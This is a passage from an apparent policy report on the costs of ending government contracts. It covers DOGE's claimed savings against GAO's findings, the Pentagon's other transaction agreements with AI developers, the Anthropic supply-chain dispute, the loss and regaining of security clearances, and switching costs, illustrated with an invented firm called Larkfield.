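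A civilian agency has to plan for this cost before it signs a multiyear contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, it must commit either the full cost of the contract or the cost of the first year plus the estimated cost of termination. Setting money aside for termination can tie up funds that are never needed, and Congress has sometimes exempted particular programs from doing so. An ordinary one-year fixed-price contract generally needs no such reserve, because the money committed to pay the price will also cover a settlement.

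The cancellation ceiling limits what the government may have to pay for ending a contract, but the contract ceiling is a poor guide to that cost when an agency buys through individual orders.

The Pentagon's cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), had a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. The Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft in October 2019 but guaranteed only $1 million of business. Amazon, which had lost the competition, sued, and a judge stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed.

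Under the usual rules, Microsoft could claim only the guaranteed minimum and a settlement for any orders it had already received. How much the Pentagon paid is unclear. The Pentagon still needed cloud computing, and in December 2022 it awarded contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. JEDI was cheap to leave partly because the lawsuit had kept the military from moving much of its work onto it.

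### The changes proposed in 2026

As of mid-October 2026, the FAR Council had not finalized its plan to cut the deadline for settlement proposals from one year to 90 days. Public comments closed on July 23. By October the Council had published eight of the 12 proposed rules planned for its overhaul of the regulation, according to FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026). The article, by the head of a technology trade group, referred to rules being finalized "over the next year". The law firm Wiley had said in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that the final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026, which now looks optimistic.

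The new deadlines would apply through the clauses in each contract, as Greenberg Traurig notes. A company with an older contract would therefore probably keep its full year unless it agreed to a change. The proposal would also cut the time for listing leftover materials and equipment from 120 days to 60.

Another proposed change would let the contracting officer decide, based on risk, whether a prime contractor's settlement proposal needs an audit. At present, the officer must send any proposal above a set value to government auditors. Schwabe, another law firm, expects that officers may settle small, well-documented claims without an audit and concentrate on large claims under noncommercial contracts awarded without competition. Many defense programs fit that description, so their contractors may see little relief.

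Fewer audits could speed up payment, but the shorter deadline may slow it down. With only 90 days, a contractor may have to estimate costs it has not finished adding up. Inside Government Contracts warns that this could expose the contractor to liability under the False Claims Act. Contracting officers could also receive more proposals that are incomplete, which would take time to sort out.

### What the terminations of 2025 saved

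DOGE, the cost-cutting office, estimated that terminating the contracts on its list saved $61 billion. It said it calculated this by taking each contract's full potential value, including options the agency had not exercised, and subtracting what the agency had obligated so far. This method assumes the government would have spent the full potential value of every contract, and it doesn't subtract what the government pays contractors to settle the terminations.

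DOGE did not follow this method consistently. When GAO compared the list with federal procurement records, it could reproduce the stated calculation for only 27.5 percent of the claimed savings. About 43 percent of the claimed savings came from contracts that agencies had terminated in whole or in part. Another $27.4 billion came from 2,503 contracts for which the records showed no termination, though agencies had reduced the funding or the ceiling of some of them. GAO could not identify the remaining contracts. It noted that the records may slightly overstate the problem, because the US Agency for International Development had lost staff and nobody updated the records for several thousand of its contracts.

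GAO then examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services and found that the agencies had deobligated $77.8 million. According to The Preamble's *DOGE Got Audited and the Receipts*, DOGE had claimed savings of $7.5 billion on the same contracts, almost a hundred times as much. The 21 contracts do not represent the whole list, and some of the lower ceilings may yet reduce future spending, but unlucky sampling can't easily explain a gap this large.

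Reporters had noticed the problem with ceilings within weeks. MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn’t add up* (2025) described an agreement under which Immigration and Customs Enforcement had ordered $3.5 million of work since late 2022. Ending it could have saved at most $4.5 million, just over half of what DOGE claimed even after correcting its data.

The evidence from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is better, because GAO tracked obligations on all 438 DHS contracts that it counted as terminated between January 20 and September 30, 2025. DHS had obligated about $1.67 billion on these contracts before ending them. By the end of March 2026, it had deobligated $249 million and obligated another $157 million. The net reduction was $92 million, compared with the potential saving of $10.5 billion that DHS had advertised.

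More than $48 million of the additional $157 million paid for continuing work on a single contract that DHS had only partly terminated, not for settlements. The final cost of the terminations may still be higher than these figures, because a contractor whose contract was terminated in September 2025 generally had until September 2026 to submit its settlement proposal.

Nearly $10 billion of the savings DHS advertised came from the ceilings of 30 information technology contracts, under which it could have placed orders until 2034. The department still needed information technology, as the Pentagon did after JEDI ended. It told the contractors that it could meet its needs through contracts open to the whole government, and it obligated $1.7 billion that way in fiscal year 2025.

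Agencies also save little if they terminate late. Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, ended a contract for staff who processed migrants in Del Rio, Texas, after it closed the facilities where they worked. By then it had obligated more than $194 million, and it deobligated only about $211,000 at termination.

The government never terminated some of the defense contracts from which DOGE claimed savings. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities, but agreed to leave the contract alone after defense officials explained the work. GAO found that DOGE had saved nothing. DOGE also claimed $4 billion from an Air Force contract to modernize networks at its bases. The Air Force had cut that contract's ceiling from $12.5 billion to $8.75 billion, but an official told GAO that the Air Force could raise the ceiling again and probably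 would if the work required it.

In another case, the Air Force cut a contract and then had to buy the same work again. It had awarded the $43.5 million contract for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, to modernize the agency's financial management. The Air Force removed optional work and option years, which reduced the contract's ceiling by more than $28 million, and DOGE counted the reduction as a saving. The Air Force then extended the contract by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work.

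## Ending prototype agreements, licenses and subcontracts

The settlement formulas in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) do not apply to many of the deals that bring frontier AI to the military. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are other transaction agreements, so the two sides set the exit terms in each agreement. The military's most sensitive use of Claude ran through Palantir's contracts, so the government had no agreement with Anthropic to end for that use.

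Other transaction agreements date from 1958, when Congress let NASA make deals that were neither procurement contracts nor grants. Congress extended the authority to defense research in 1989 and later to prototypes. These agreements suit companies that do not want to rebuild their accounting to satisfy procurement rules. On March 6, 2025, the defense secretary made them a default choice for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, according to *DoW Other Transactions*, a reference page from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government.

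AI developers supplied models through companies such as Palantir and Amazon because a model has to run on an approved network, and those companies already had approved networks for classified work.

### What officials have to settle in advance

A contracting officer working under the FAR gets a finished termination clause. An agreements officer, who signs and ends other transaction agreements, has to negotiate one. The main official advice is in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), which recommends settling these points before anyone signs:

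- who may end the agreement, wholly or in part, and on what grounds
- how much notice they must give
- how to calculate any payment due
- what the government gets back, such as its money or the software and data produced so far
- whether the government may change the terms without the company's consent, and what it pays for doing so
- how to resolve disagreements

The office advises the government to keep a right to end the agreement if funding runs out. The company may want a right to leave too, for example if the technology's commercial prospects no longer justify the company's investment or if the government acts too slowly. A change in the company's team can also be a ground for ending the agreement, which could matter to an AI developer that changes its cloud host halfway through a project.

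Disagreements under an other transaction agreement are harder to handle than those under an ordinary contract because the Contract Disputes Act does not apply. Under that law, a contractor submits a claim to the contracting officer and can appeal the officer's decision to a board or a court. The parties to an other transaction agreement have to write their own procedure, with deadlines for raising a problem and perhaps a mediator. Without one, they may first have to argue about where the dispute should be heard.

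The exit terms can also change once a prototype succeeds. If the government awarded the prototype agreement competitively, it can move into production without a new competition. HigherGov's database lists the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed, so both could qualify. The production deal may be another negotiated agreement or a FAR contract. Under a FAR contract, the standard termination clause and the Contract Disputes Act apply. Several defense organizations can sign separate production deals based on one prototype, so the government might have to end several agreements to drop one product.

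### A project that stops midway

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, signs a $10 million prototype agreement with four milestones. The government will pay $1 million for a design, $3 million for a working version, $4 million for a field trial and $2 million for final delivery. Larkfield expects to spend $9 million on the whole project.

The government ends the project halfway through the field trial. Larkfield has passed two milestones and received $4 million. It has spent $5.4 million, including $1.8 million on the trial, and closing down the project will cost another $0.2 million. The Pentagon's guide mentions three ways to calculate what a company is owed at this point. The table compares them with the FAR's main fixed-price clause, assuming the negotiated agreement does not cover the cost of closing down.

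| In millions of dollars | Owed for the unfinished trial | Total received | Gain or loss after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unless the milestone is complete | 0 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| Costs spent before termination | 1.8 | 5.8 | +0.2 |
| Share of the milestone completed | 2.0 | 6.0 | +0.4 |
| FAR fixed-price clause | 2.2 | 6.2 | +0.6 |

Under the strictest rule, Larkfield loses $1.6 million even though it did nothing wrong. If the government had instead ended the project the day after the second milestone, Larkfield would have made $0.2 million after closing costs. A company can protect itself by asking for smaller, more frequent milestones or for payment in advance, though advance payment moves the risk to the government.

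A small prototype agreement is probably cheaper to end than a FAR contract of the same size. The company has agreed to carry the risk between milestones, and the acquisition office advises against audits for most fixed-amount agreements. If later milestones are optional, the government can decline to fund the next one, which then never becomes part of the agreement. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) argues for keeping this freedom by giving officials guidance but no binding rules beyond the statutes.

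If an agreement doesn't give the government a right to end it, a court has no standard clause to read in. Ending the agreement could then be a breach, and the company could claim the profit it expected to earn.

This hardly matters for a $2 million prototype, but it would for something like Microsoft's deal to supply soldiers with augmented-reality goggles, an other transaction agreement with a $22 billion ceiling.

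By this reasoning, the four AI agreements look cheap to leave, because their amounts are fixed and the government committed little money at signing. But the public does not know how the companies earn their payments or what notice either side must give.

### When the agency has no contract with the developer

An agency that wants a model removed from a prime contractor's system has to act through the prime. It can change the requirement so that the model no longer meets it, bar the product, or direct the prime to remove the model.

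Directing the prime contractor to make the removal is the most orderly of these options. Under many procurement contracts, the contracting officer can order the removal under the Changes clause, and the prime can ask for more time and money. Under the standard contract for commercial products, both parties must agree to any change in terms, so if the prime refuses, the agency has to bargain or terminate. Under an other transaction agreement, the government can impose a change only if it negotiated the right to do so.

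On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's case against the government, the version the Pentagon proposed to Anthropic would have let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. A prime contractor that had to accept such a provision could not keep using a model whose developer refused it.

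A ban on the product affects suppliers that the agency cannot instruct directly. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) called the supply-chain risk designation a very blunt tool, but arguably the best one the Pentagon had to stop other contractors from using Claude in their products. The Pentagon had prepared for such bans before the dispute. The 2023 guide told officials to ensure that agreements involving national security systems let the government exclude suppliers on a restricted list, citing the same statute that Hegseth later used against Anthropic.

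Hegseth also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Axios noted that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the company. In August 2026 the district court ruled that this wider ban exceeded the statute and that the designation itself was unlawful, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The government therefore doesn't need a designation to choose what goes into its own systems, but its legal case is much weaker when it tries to control a contractor's other business.

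If the agency terminates the prime contract for convenience, the prime contractor must end the related subcontracts and can claim from the agency what it owes on them.

If the agency wants only one product removed, the prime's contract continues and the license ends according to its own terms. Suppose Larkfield's license to the prime has two years left and can't be ended early. Larkfield normally has no claim against the government, but the prime may owe it the remaining fees and will probably ask the government to cover them as part of the cost of the change.

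If a prime contractor doesn't pass the government's termination right down to its subcontracts, the government can end its agreement with the prime while the prime remains bound to the developer. A careful prime therefore writes that right into its subcontracts. Standard clauses and long practice encourage this in FAR contracts. For other transaction agreements, the acquisition office only advises officials to consider which terms the company should pass down to its suppliers.

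A model hosted in the cloud is usually simpler to drop. The agency has a contract with Amazon or Microsoft, which offers several models and typically charges for each by use. The agency can stop using one model without terminating the cloud contract, but adapting whatever it has built on that model can be difficult.

The government can end sales quickly when it controls the contract, as it did with direct sales of Claude to civilian agencies. In August 2025 GSA, which buys for agencies across the government, offered Claude to each of them for $1 for up to a year. Executive agencies could also buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts (GSA, 2025). PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports that GSA terminated the $1 deal and removed Anthropic from the schedule on the day Hegseth announced the ban. By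 contrast, the work that ran through Palantir was still moving to other models in September.

### Which license terms survive

A developer's commercial license often still applies when the Pentagon buys the software. Under Defense Department rules, agencies buy commercial software on the terms the seller offers the public, unless those terms conflict with procurement law or do not meet the users' needs. An open-ended promise to cover the seller's legal losses is a common term that fails this test, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided.

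A contractor's right to cut off the customer during a dispute is also doubtful. Trope (2026) points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in defense procurement contracts requires a contractor to keep working until the dispute is over. Commercial contracts seldom impose this duty, and an other transaction agreement includes it only if the parties add it. OpenAI's statement that it could terminate if the government broke the terms is therefore more plausible under its prototype agreement than it would be under a FAR contract.

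Restrictions on use remain in force if the customer accepts them. By January 2026, the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce the policy or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so the policy was, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it, "a purely contractual limit".

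Accounts of Anthropic's technical control differ. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic's classified deployment included outside filters that could refuse requests, and company engineers who could monitor them. According to the court, the monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the risk scores it recorded. The court's account is more reliable because it comes from sworn evidence that the government did not dispute.

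So if Anthropic's license had ended, the company could not have switched the model off. Palantir or the government would have had to remove it. OpenAI is in a stronger position because it runs its own safety controls on a cloud service and says it can keep updating them.

OpenAI's right to terminate the contract still depends on what counts as a violation. The company says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later policy changes would not loosen the limits. According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions on the published wording disagreed. If those lawyers are right, the Pentagon could relax one of its own directives and use the model in a way OpenAI opposes without giving the company grounds to terminate.

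The government worries that it may lose the license rights it needs to maintain a system when the supplier leaves. Trope traces this worry to weapons programs. In 2006 GAO reported that a lack of rights to technical data had hampered Army and Air Force plans to maintain equipment such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In guidance from August 2025, the Pentagon therefore tells contracting officers to seek the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. The usual rights cover operating, maintaining and installing a product and training its users, but not upgrading it.

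An agreement can let the government keep the software and data created during a project, which could include test results and the code that connects a model to military systems. These rights are of limited help with a frontier model, because the model existed before the project and the developer is unlikely to hand it over. If the license gives only access to a hosted service, the government loses the use of the model when the license ends.

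### Which instrument covers each AI agreement

The legal form is clearest for the four agreements of 2025. The Department of War described OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" in its notice, and it used the same words in the other three notices. Each award number also has a 9 as its ninth character, the Pentagon's code for a prototype or production agreement of this kind.

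| Agreement or route | Legal form | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Other transaction agreement | Much of the text, which the Pentagon redacted before release |
| OpenAI on classified networks, February 2026 | Apparently a change to its prototype agreement | The final text, apart from clauses OpenAI has quoted |
| xAI on classified networks, February 2026 | Not public | The agreement |
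| Eight agreements for classified networks, May 2026 | Not public | Full terms and dollar amounts |
| Claude through Palantir | License or subcontract under Palantir's contracts | The terms between the two companies |
| Claude through GSA, 2025 | Procurement through GSA; terminated in February 2026 | Any settlement |
| AI developers' work for intelligence agencies | Not public | Nearly everything |

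OpenAI's terms remain uncertain even with the released papers. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed modification was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. The Intercept is still waiting for equivalent papers on the other companies' classified work.

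A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight companies in the May 2026 announcement were already on contract, while others were still finalizing the details. The companies still finalizing details may have had no binding agreement to end.

A missing record is also weak evidence that no agreement exists. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The database that lists them now redirects to a site that requires a login. Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract to train Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, on an AI platform. The contract had drawn almost no attention, although it had paid OpenAI about 75 percent more than the sum obligated on the company's well-known prototype agreement. Poulson attributes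 the lack of attention at least partly to the reporting rules for other transaction agreements, which suggests, but does not prove, that the contract is one.

Intelligence agencies publish the least about their contracts. The California court found that US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CIA deals with the company directly or through a host such as Amazon, or what either side would owe if it ended the arrangement.

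## Closing or moving cleared staff and classified facilities

A company can lose the right to use its clearances and secure rooms within days of its last classified contract ending. Getting that right back may take more than a year, because the company may have to repeat most of the process it first went through to do classified work.

### How a company enters classified work

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the federal rule, requires a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance to sponsor the company. The sponsor can act whenever the company needs classified information, including while it is still competing for the contract.

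The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines the company on the Pentagon's behalf. The company must be organized and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and employ enough cleared people to follow the security rules. The senior manager, the security officer and the person in charge of detecting insider threats each need a personal clearance. The company can be cleared without having a secure room, because its clearance depends on who owns and runs it, not on its buildings.

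DCSA publishes no average time for granting a facility clearance. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a company has 20 days after DCSA accepts the sponsorship to send its ownership and governance papers, and 45 days to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers. DCSA returns 67 percent of packages as incomplete. Many companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies and investors that own them. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while its checks continue.

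Foreign ownership can hold a company up or keep it out. DCSA asks whether a foreign investor, lender or customer could influence the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms the classified work. Where the concern is ownership, the usual remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- An investor with no right to a board seat may need only a board resolution that shuts it out of classified information.
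- An investor with a board seat but no control may need a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director.
- An investor that controls the company may keep a minority of board seats under a special security agreement. Access to Top Secret information may then require a separate finding that it is consistent with national security.
- A controlling investor can instead hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens, which leaves the company's access unrestricted.

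These checks continue after the company has its clearance. It must tell DCSA when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and it can lose its standing if it refuses a remedy. The paperwork can be heavy for a company that does business worldwide, as many AI developers do. At the March meeting of NISPPAC, a committee where government and industry discuss contractor security, an industry member complained that one question about agreements with foreign persons takes companies months to answer (NISPPAC, 2026).

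Employees need their own clearances. Under the eCFR rules, each person must have government approval, a need to know the particular information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The company may request clearances only for the people its work requires, so it cannot clear extra staff in case it wins a contract later. Non-citizens can get access only in rare cases, and never to Top Secret or intelligence information, which complicates classified work for an AI developer with many foreign researchers.

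A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 243 days on average, according to the latest DCSA figures reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. DCSA can grant temporary access sooner, normally for up to a year, if it finds nothing adverse.

These averages look worse than older ones partly because DCSA now counts every case. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees clearance reform, gave 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, but it covered the whole government and left out the slowest tenth of cases. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that a GAO review found 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, and a third of it off by more than 20 percent. The averages show that clearing a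 new employee takes months, but they are too unreliable for planning a start date.

#### Rooms, networks and costs

A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval from DCSA to store classified material. This can require certified safes, a vault or a specially built room with alarms and guards who respond to them. Jones cites a GAO finding that about 5,000 facilities, or 40 percent of those in the program, hold no classified material on site.

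An industry member pressing for faster approvals at a NISPPAC meeting estimated that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months for companies that do need secure rooms. Since January 2026, companies have been able to approve some of their own storage areas by following DCSA's procedures, which should shorten the wait for simpler rooms. DCSA told the same meeting that it takes an average of 64 days to authorize a contractor's classified computer system. That figure does not cover approving an AI model to run on a military network, which is a different process.

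The government charges no fee for either kind of clearance, so a company's costs come mainly from security staff, construction and waiting. An engineer paid $200,000 a year who has no other work during a 243-day wait costs the company about $133,000 in salary. Most companies can find such an engineer unclassified work, but the delays are still costly. A defense official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot program had cut the time needed to give contractors' staff access to a category of intelligence material by 60 to 80 percent, and that this recovered about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

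Construction costs depend on the site and the information it will hold, and a change in standards can raise them. An industry member warned NISPPAC that a new government tool for assessing the risk of electronic eavesdropping tended to rate every site "high risk", which would force companies to pay for refits.

### What happens when the work ends

A termination notice does not cancel the company's facility clearance. Under the eCFR rule, the clearance lasts until the government ends it or the company asks to give it up. DCSA can end it administratively once the company no longer needs classified information, after consulting the agencies the company works for. The rule sets no deadline for this. A company with a second classified contract still needs classified information, so it can keep its clearance.

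DCSA can also revoke the clearance of a company that cannot or will not protect secrets. A milder step, invalidation, bars the company from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. Both are rare. Jones found 24 invalidations and no revocations in DCSA's budget figures for fiscal 2025, when the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances.

Even a supply-chain risk designation does not automatically end a company's clearances. Days after the formal designation, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (March 9, 2026) stated that the Pentagon had kept the company's facility clearance and its employees' clearances in place. The complaint is one side's account, but the government could easily have checked this claim.

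#### The employees

When a contract ends, the company removes access from employees who no longer need it, but many of them remain eligible. Access is permission to see classified information for current work. Eligibility is the government's finding that it can trust the person with such information.

If the company expects an employee to need access again, it can keep that person in the system. DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* lets the company decide whether that expectation is reasonable and sets no time limit. The employee stays under continuous vetting, which uses automated government record checks, and the company provides annual training and reports any adverse information. When the company gets new classified work, it can restore access by updating the employee's record if the employee is still eligible. DCSA does not treat this as building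 a prohibited reserve of cleared employees.

The arrangement depends on the company keeping its facility clearance. If that clearance ends, the company has to debrief all its cleared employees, reminding them of their duty to keep secrets, and none of them can see classified information at the company.

The commonly cited limit for returning after a break is 24 months. It comes from Pentagon policy outside the industrial security rules in part 117. Those rules don't include the limit, but they require a new government decision if a person lost eligibility because of a break in employment. According to *Does Your Security Clearance Expire When You Leave the Military?*, the 24-month limit applies to breaks in access as well as employment. The U.S. Army gives the same limit for people who leave military, civilian or contractor jobs. *Sitting in LOJ?* quotes an instruction requiring a new initial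 investigation after a two-year break.

The 24-month limit may be getting longer. ClearanceJobs has reported that newer vetting guidelines let people return up to 36 months after leaving if they submit a new questionnaire and fingerprints and nothing worrying turns up. Kyzer, who writes for the site, earlier reported that a DCSA official said the limit could move from two years to three. A company would be wise to plan on 24 months until its customer confirms the longer period.

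A shorter break doesn't guarantee a quick return either. An agency may refuse to rely on an investigation more than seven years old, according to *The 24-Month Clock*. This limit could affect more people over time, because DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended routine reinvestigations of contractors' employees, who now submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

#### Documents, equipment and the secure room

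At the end of a classified contract, the company must return the information the government supplied and anything it was due to deliver. It may keep copies for two years unless the agency objects, and for longer only with the agency's permission. If its facility clearance ends while it still holds copies, it must return them or dispose of them as instructed.

An AI developer may have test results, user logs or a model that it has trained further on classified data. Under the eCFR rules, new material that restates or incorporates classified information is also classified, so the developer would probably have to leave the further-trained model behind, even if it owned the original model.

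Computers can be harder to clear out than paper because deleted data may remain on a drive. Industry members told NISPPAC that, for the most restricted programs, individual officials give conflicting directions on how to destroy equipment. A company that follows the wrong directions may have to redo the work, so it has reason to get its instructions in writing before it closes the room.

After a contract ends, a company cannot use its secure room for classified storage without a facility clearance and a government need, even if the walls and alarms are still in place. Few ordinary tenants would pay extra for the added security. A termination settlement may cover some of the remaining rent, but it will not keep the room approved for future work. A company that hopes to return to classified work must therefore choose between paying for an idle room and giving it up, which may mean having to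 get another one accredited.

### Coming back after 18 months

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, has 12 engineers with Top Secret clearances, a secure room and a small classified network. Its last work for the military command ends, and eight of the engineers leave for other companies. The command invites Larkfield back 18 months later, and Larkfield hires eight engineers who have never held clearances.

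The table compares two versions of those 18 months. In the first, Larkfield kept a small classified contract with another customer, which let it keep the room and network. In the second, it had no classified work, DCSA ended its facility clearance, and it gave up the room. The times are counted from the invitation and use the averages and estimates given above.

| What Larkfield needs | Kept another classified contract | Lost its facility clearance |
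|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Already has it | New sponsorship, with no published processing time |
| Access for the four remaining engineers | Days | After the facility clearance, perhaps with new investigations |
| Access for the eight new engineers | About 8 months | About 8 months, or longer if the facility clearance is late |
| Secure room | Already has it | 12 to 18 months |
| Classified network | Already has it | About 2 months after the room |
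| Full team at work | About 8 months | 14 to 20 months |

The version of Larkfield that kept a contract can put four engineers to work almost at once, and the other eight could follow quickly if it hired people who already had clearances. The version that lost its clearance will not be fully back until 32 to 38 months after it left, even if the facility clearance comes through before the room is ready.

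After the 18-month gap, the four engineers who stayed may also need new investigations if Larkfield takes more than six months to regain its facility clearance, because their break in access would then pass 24 months. An interim facility clearance could prevent this, but DCSA has complete discretion over whether to grant one. If Larkfield took on a foreign investor during the break, agreeing on safeguards with DCSA could add another delay.

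No rule stops Larkfield from returning, and the command could sponsor it on the day of the invitation. But a command that needs the program this year may buy from someone else, which would make Larkfield's departure permanent in practice. The full delay of 14 to 20 months applies only if Larkfield must rebuild its own secure rooms. It could avoid much of that delay by working in the command's rooms or renting space.

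### Whom the clearances tie down

Cleared employees are the least tied to a particular company. DCSA takes up to two days to move someone who already has a clearance between organizations within the Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). A rival that wins Larkfield's work can hire Larkfield's engineers and have them cleared for the new job long before Larkfield could clear replacements. This makes it easier for the government to change suppliers and harder for the losing company to win the work back.

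Some moves take much longer. An unresolved continuous vetting alert can stop an employee from joining a new contract or a special access program, which has tighter security than ordinary classified work. ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable timeline for resolving these alerts. Moves between agencies may also be slower than moves within the Pentagon. GAO said in January 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lacked reliable data on how far agencies accept one another's clearances.

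Secure rooms limit a company more than cleared staff do, because it can move the staff to another customer's site but not the rooms. Shared space is beginning to change this. A pilot program created by the 2025 defense authorization act lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building their own facilities. DCSA has also announced a setup that connects such sites to cloud networks under a single authorization and stores no data on site.

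Larkfield could use a shared site to avoid the longest wait in the table and return in perhaps eight months instead of 14 to 20. It would still need a sponsor, a facility clearance and cleared people. A defense official told NISPPAC that shared services would resolve up to 70 percent of the problems identified in a study of acquisition security, though this is a forecast for a program still in its early stages. The largest AI developers already avoid much of the construction by using a cloud host's data centers, but this makes them depend on the host.

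The government has difficulty leaving a supplier when few other cleared companies make what it needs. Cleared companies are not scarce overall, since the GAO figures imply about 12,500 facilities in the program. But a new competitor needs a sponsor that requires its work, and it cannot get a team cleared in advance. If an agency sponsors a second supplier only after a dispute with the first, it may have to keep the first for many months. It can reduce this risk by sponsoring several companies during a competition, provided they need classified information to compete.

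Anthropic's early work suggests how long it can take a company to enter classified work. It began building the infrastructure, partnerships and approvals for government work in 2023, and its models began entering classified systems in 2024. According to the company, they were reportedly still the only frontier models on the Pentagon's classified systems in March 2026. The complaint quotes an official as telling the press during the dispute that "we need them and we need them now".

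These statements are evidence that the government depended on Anthropic, but they do not show that clearances were the main cause. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it was hard to replace, and the complaint also quotes officials saying that rival models were "just behind" in specialized government uses, which is a difference in quality rather than clearances. The Pentagon found other willing suppliers within months. Even so, when Hegseth announced the ban in February, he ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

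## Replacing a product that military work has been built around

An agency can often find a substitute for a product months before anyone can use it for real work, because people have arranged data, software and habits around the old product and have to redo much of that for the new one. Economists call the money and time this takes the switching cost. It can keep an agency with a supplier even when ending the contract would cost almost nothing.

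### Investments that fit only one relationship

The economist Oliver Williamson used the term asset specificity for how much value an investment loses outside the business relationship it was made for. An ordinary server has low specificity because another customer can use it, while a mold that shapes one customer's part has high specificity. Williamson argued that many firms may compete for the first contract, but once the winner and the customer have made highly specific investments, neither can easily find an equally good partner elsewhere.

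Both sides of a defense contract invest in this way. Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, might spend $2 million training its program to recognize the vehicles one military command looks for, as seen through one type of camera. If Larkfield could reuse only $200,000 of that work for other customers, the remaining $1.8 million would have value only while the command keeps buying. The command has trained its analysts on Larkfield's screens and paid a prime contractor to connect the program to its classified system. Neither the training nor the connection would be worth much if the command switched to a rival's program. Cleared engineers and secure rooms are less specific to one customer, since other government customers can use them.

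Suppose a rival offers to do Larkfield's job for $1 million a year, and switching would cost the command $1.5 million. If the command expects to need the program for five more years, the rival would cost $6.5 million in all, so switching saves money only if Larkfield charges more than $1.3 million a year. Larkfield can therefore charge up to 30 percent more than its rival and keep the customer. If the command needed the program for only two more years, Larkfield could charge up to 75 percent more, because the command would have less time to recover the cost of switching.

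### Finding every use

A replacement team first has to find out where the product runs. Contract records show what the agency bought directly, but they may not list a model inside another company's software, and they won't list the prompts and small programs that users have written. So the team has to search network logs and question the prime contractors and users.

The official records are often poor. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) cites an earlier review that found some federal agencies had inconsistent and incomplete data on their own software licenses. Better catalogs may be coming, since a January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) gave its components 30 days to deliver updated catalogs of their data and system interfaces. These would show a team at least some of the places where one system calls on another.

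Connections to other software that the team misses cause trouble later. For example, if nobody tells the team that a mapping tool imports Larkfield's vehicle labels every night, the map will stop updating when the program is removed.

### Authorizing the substitute

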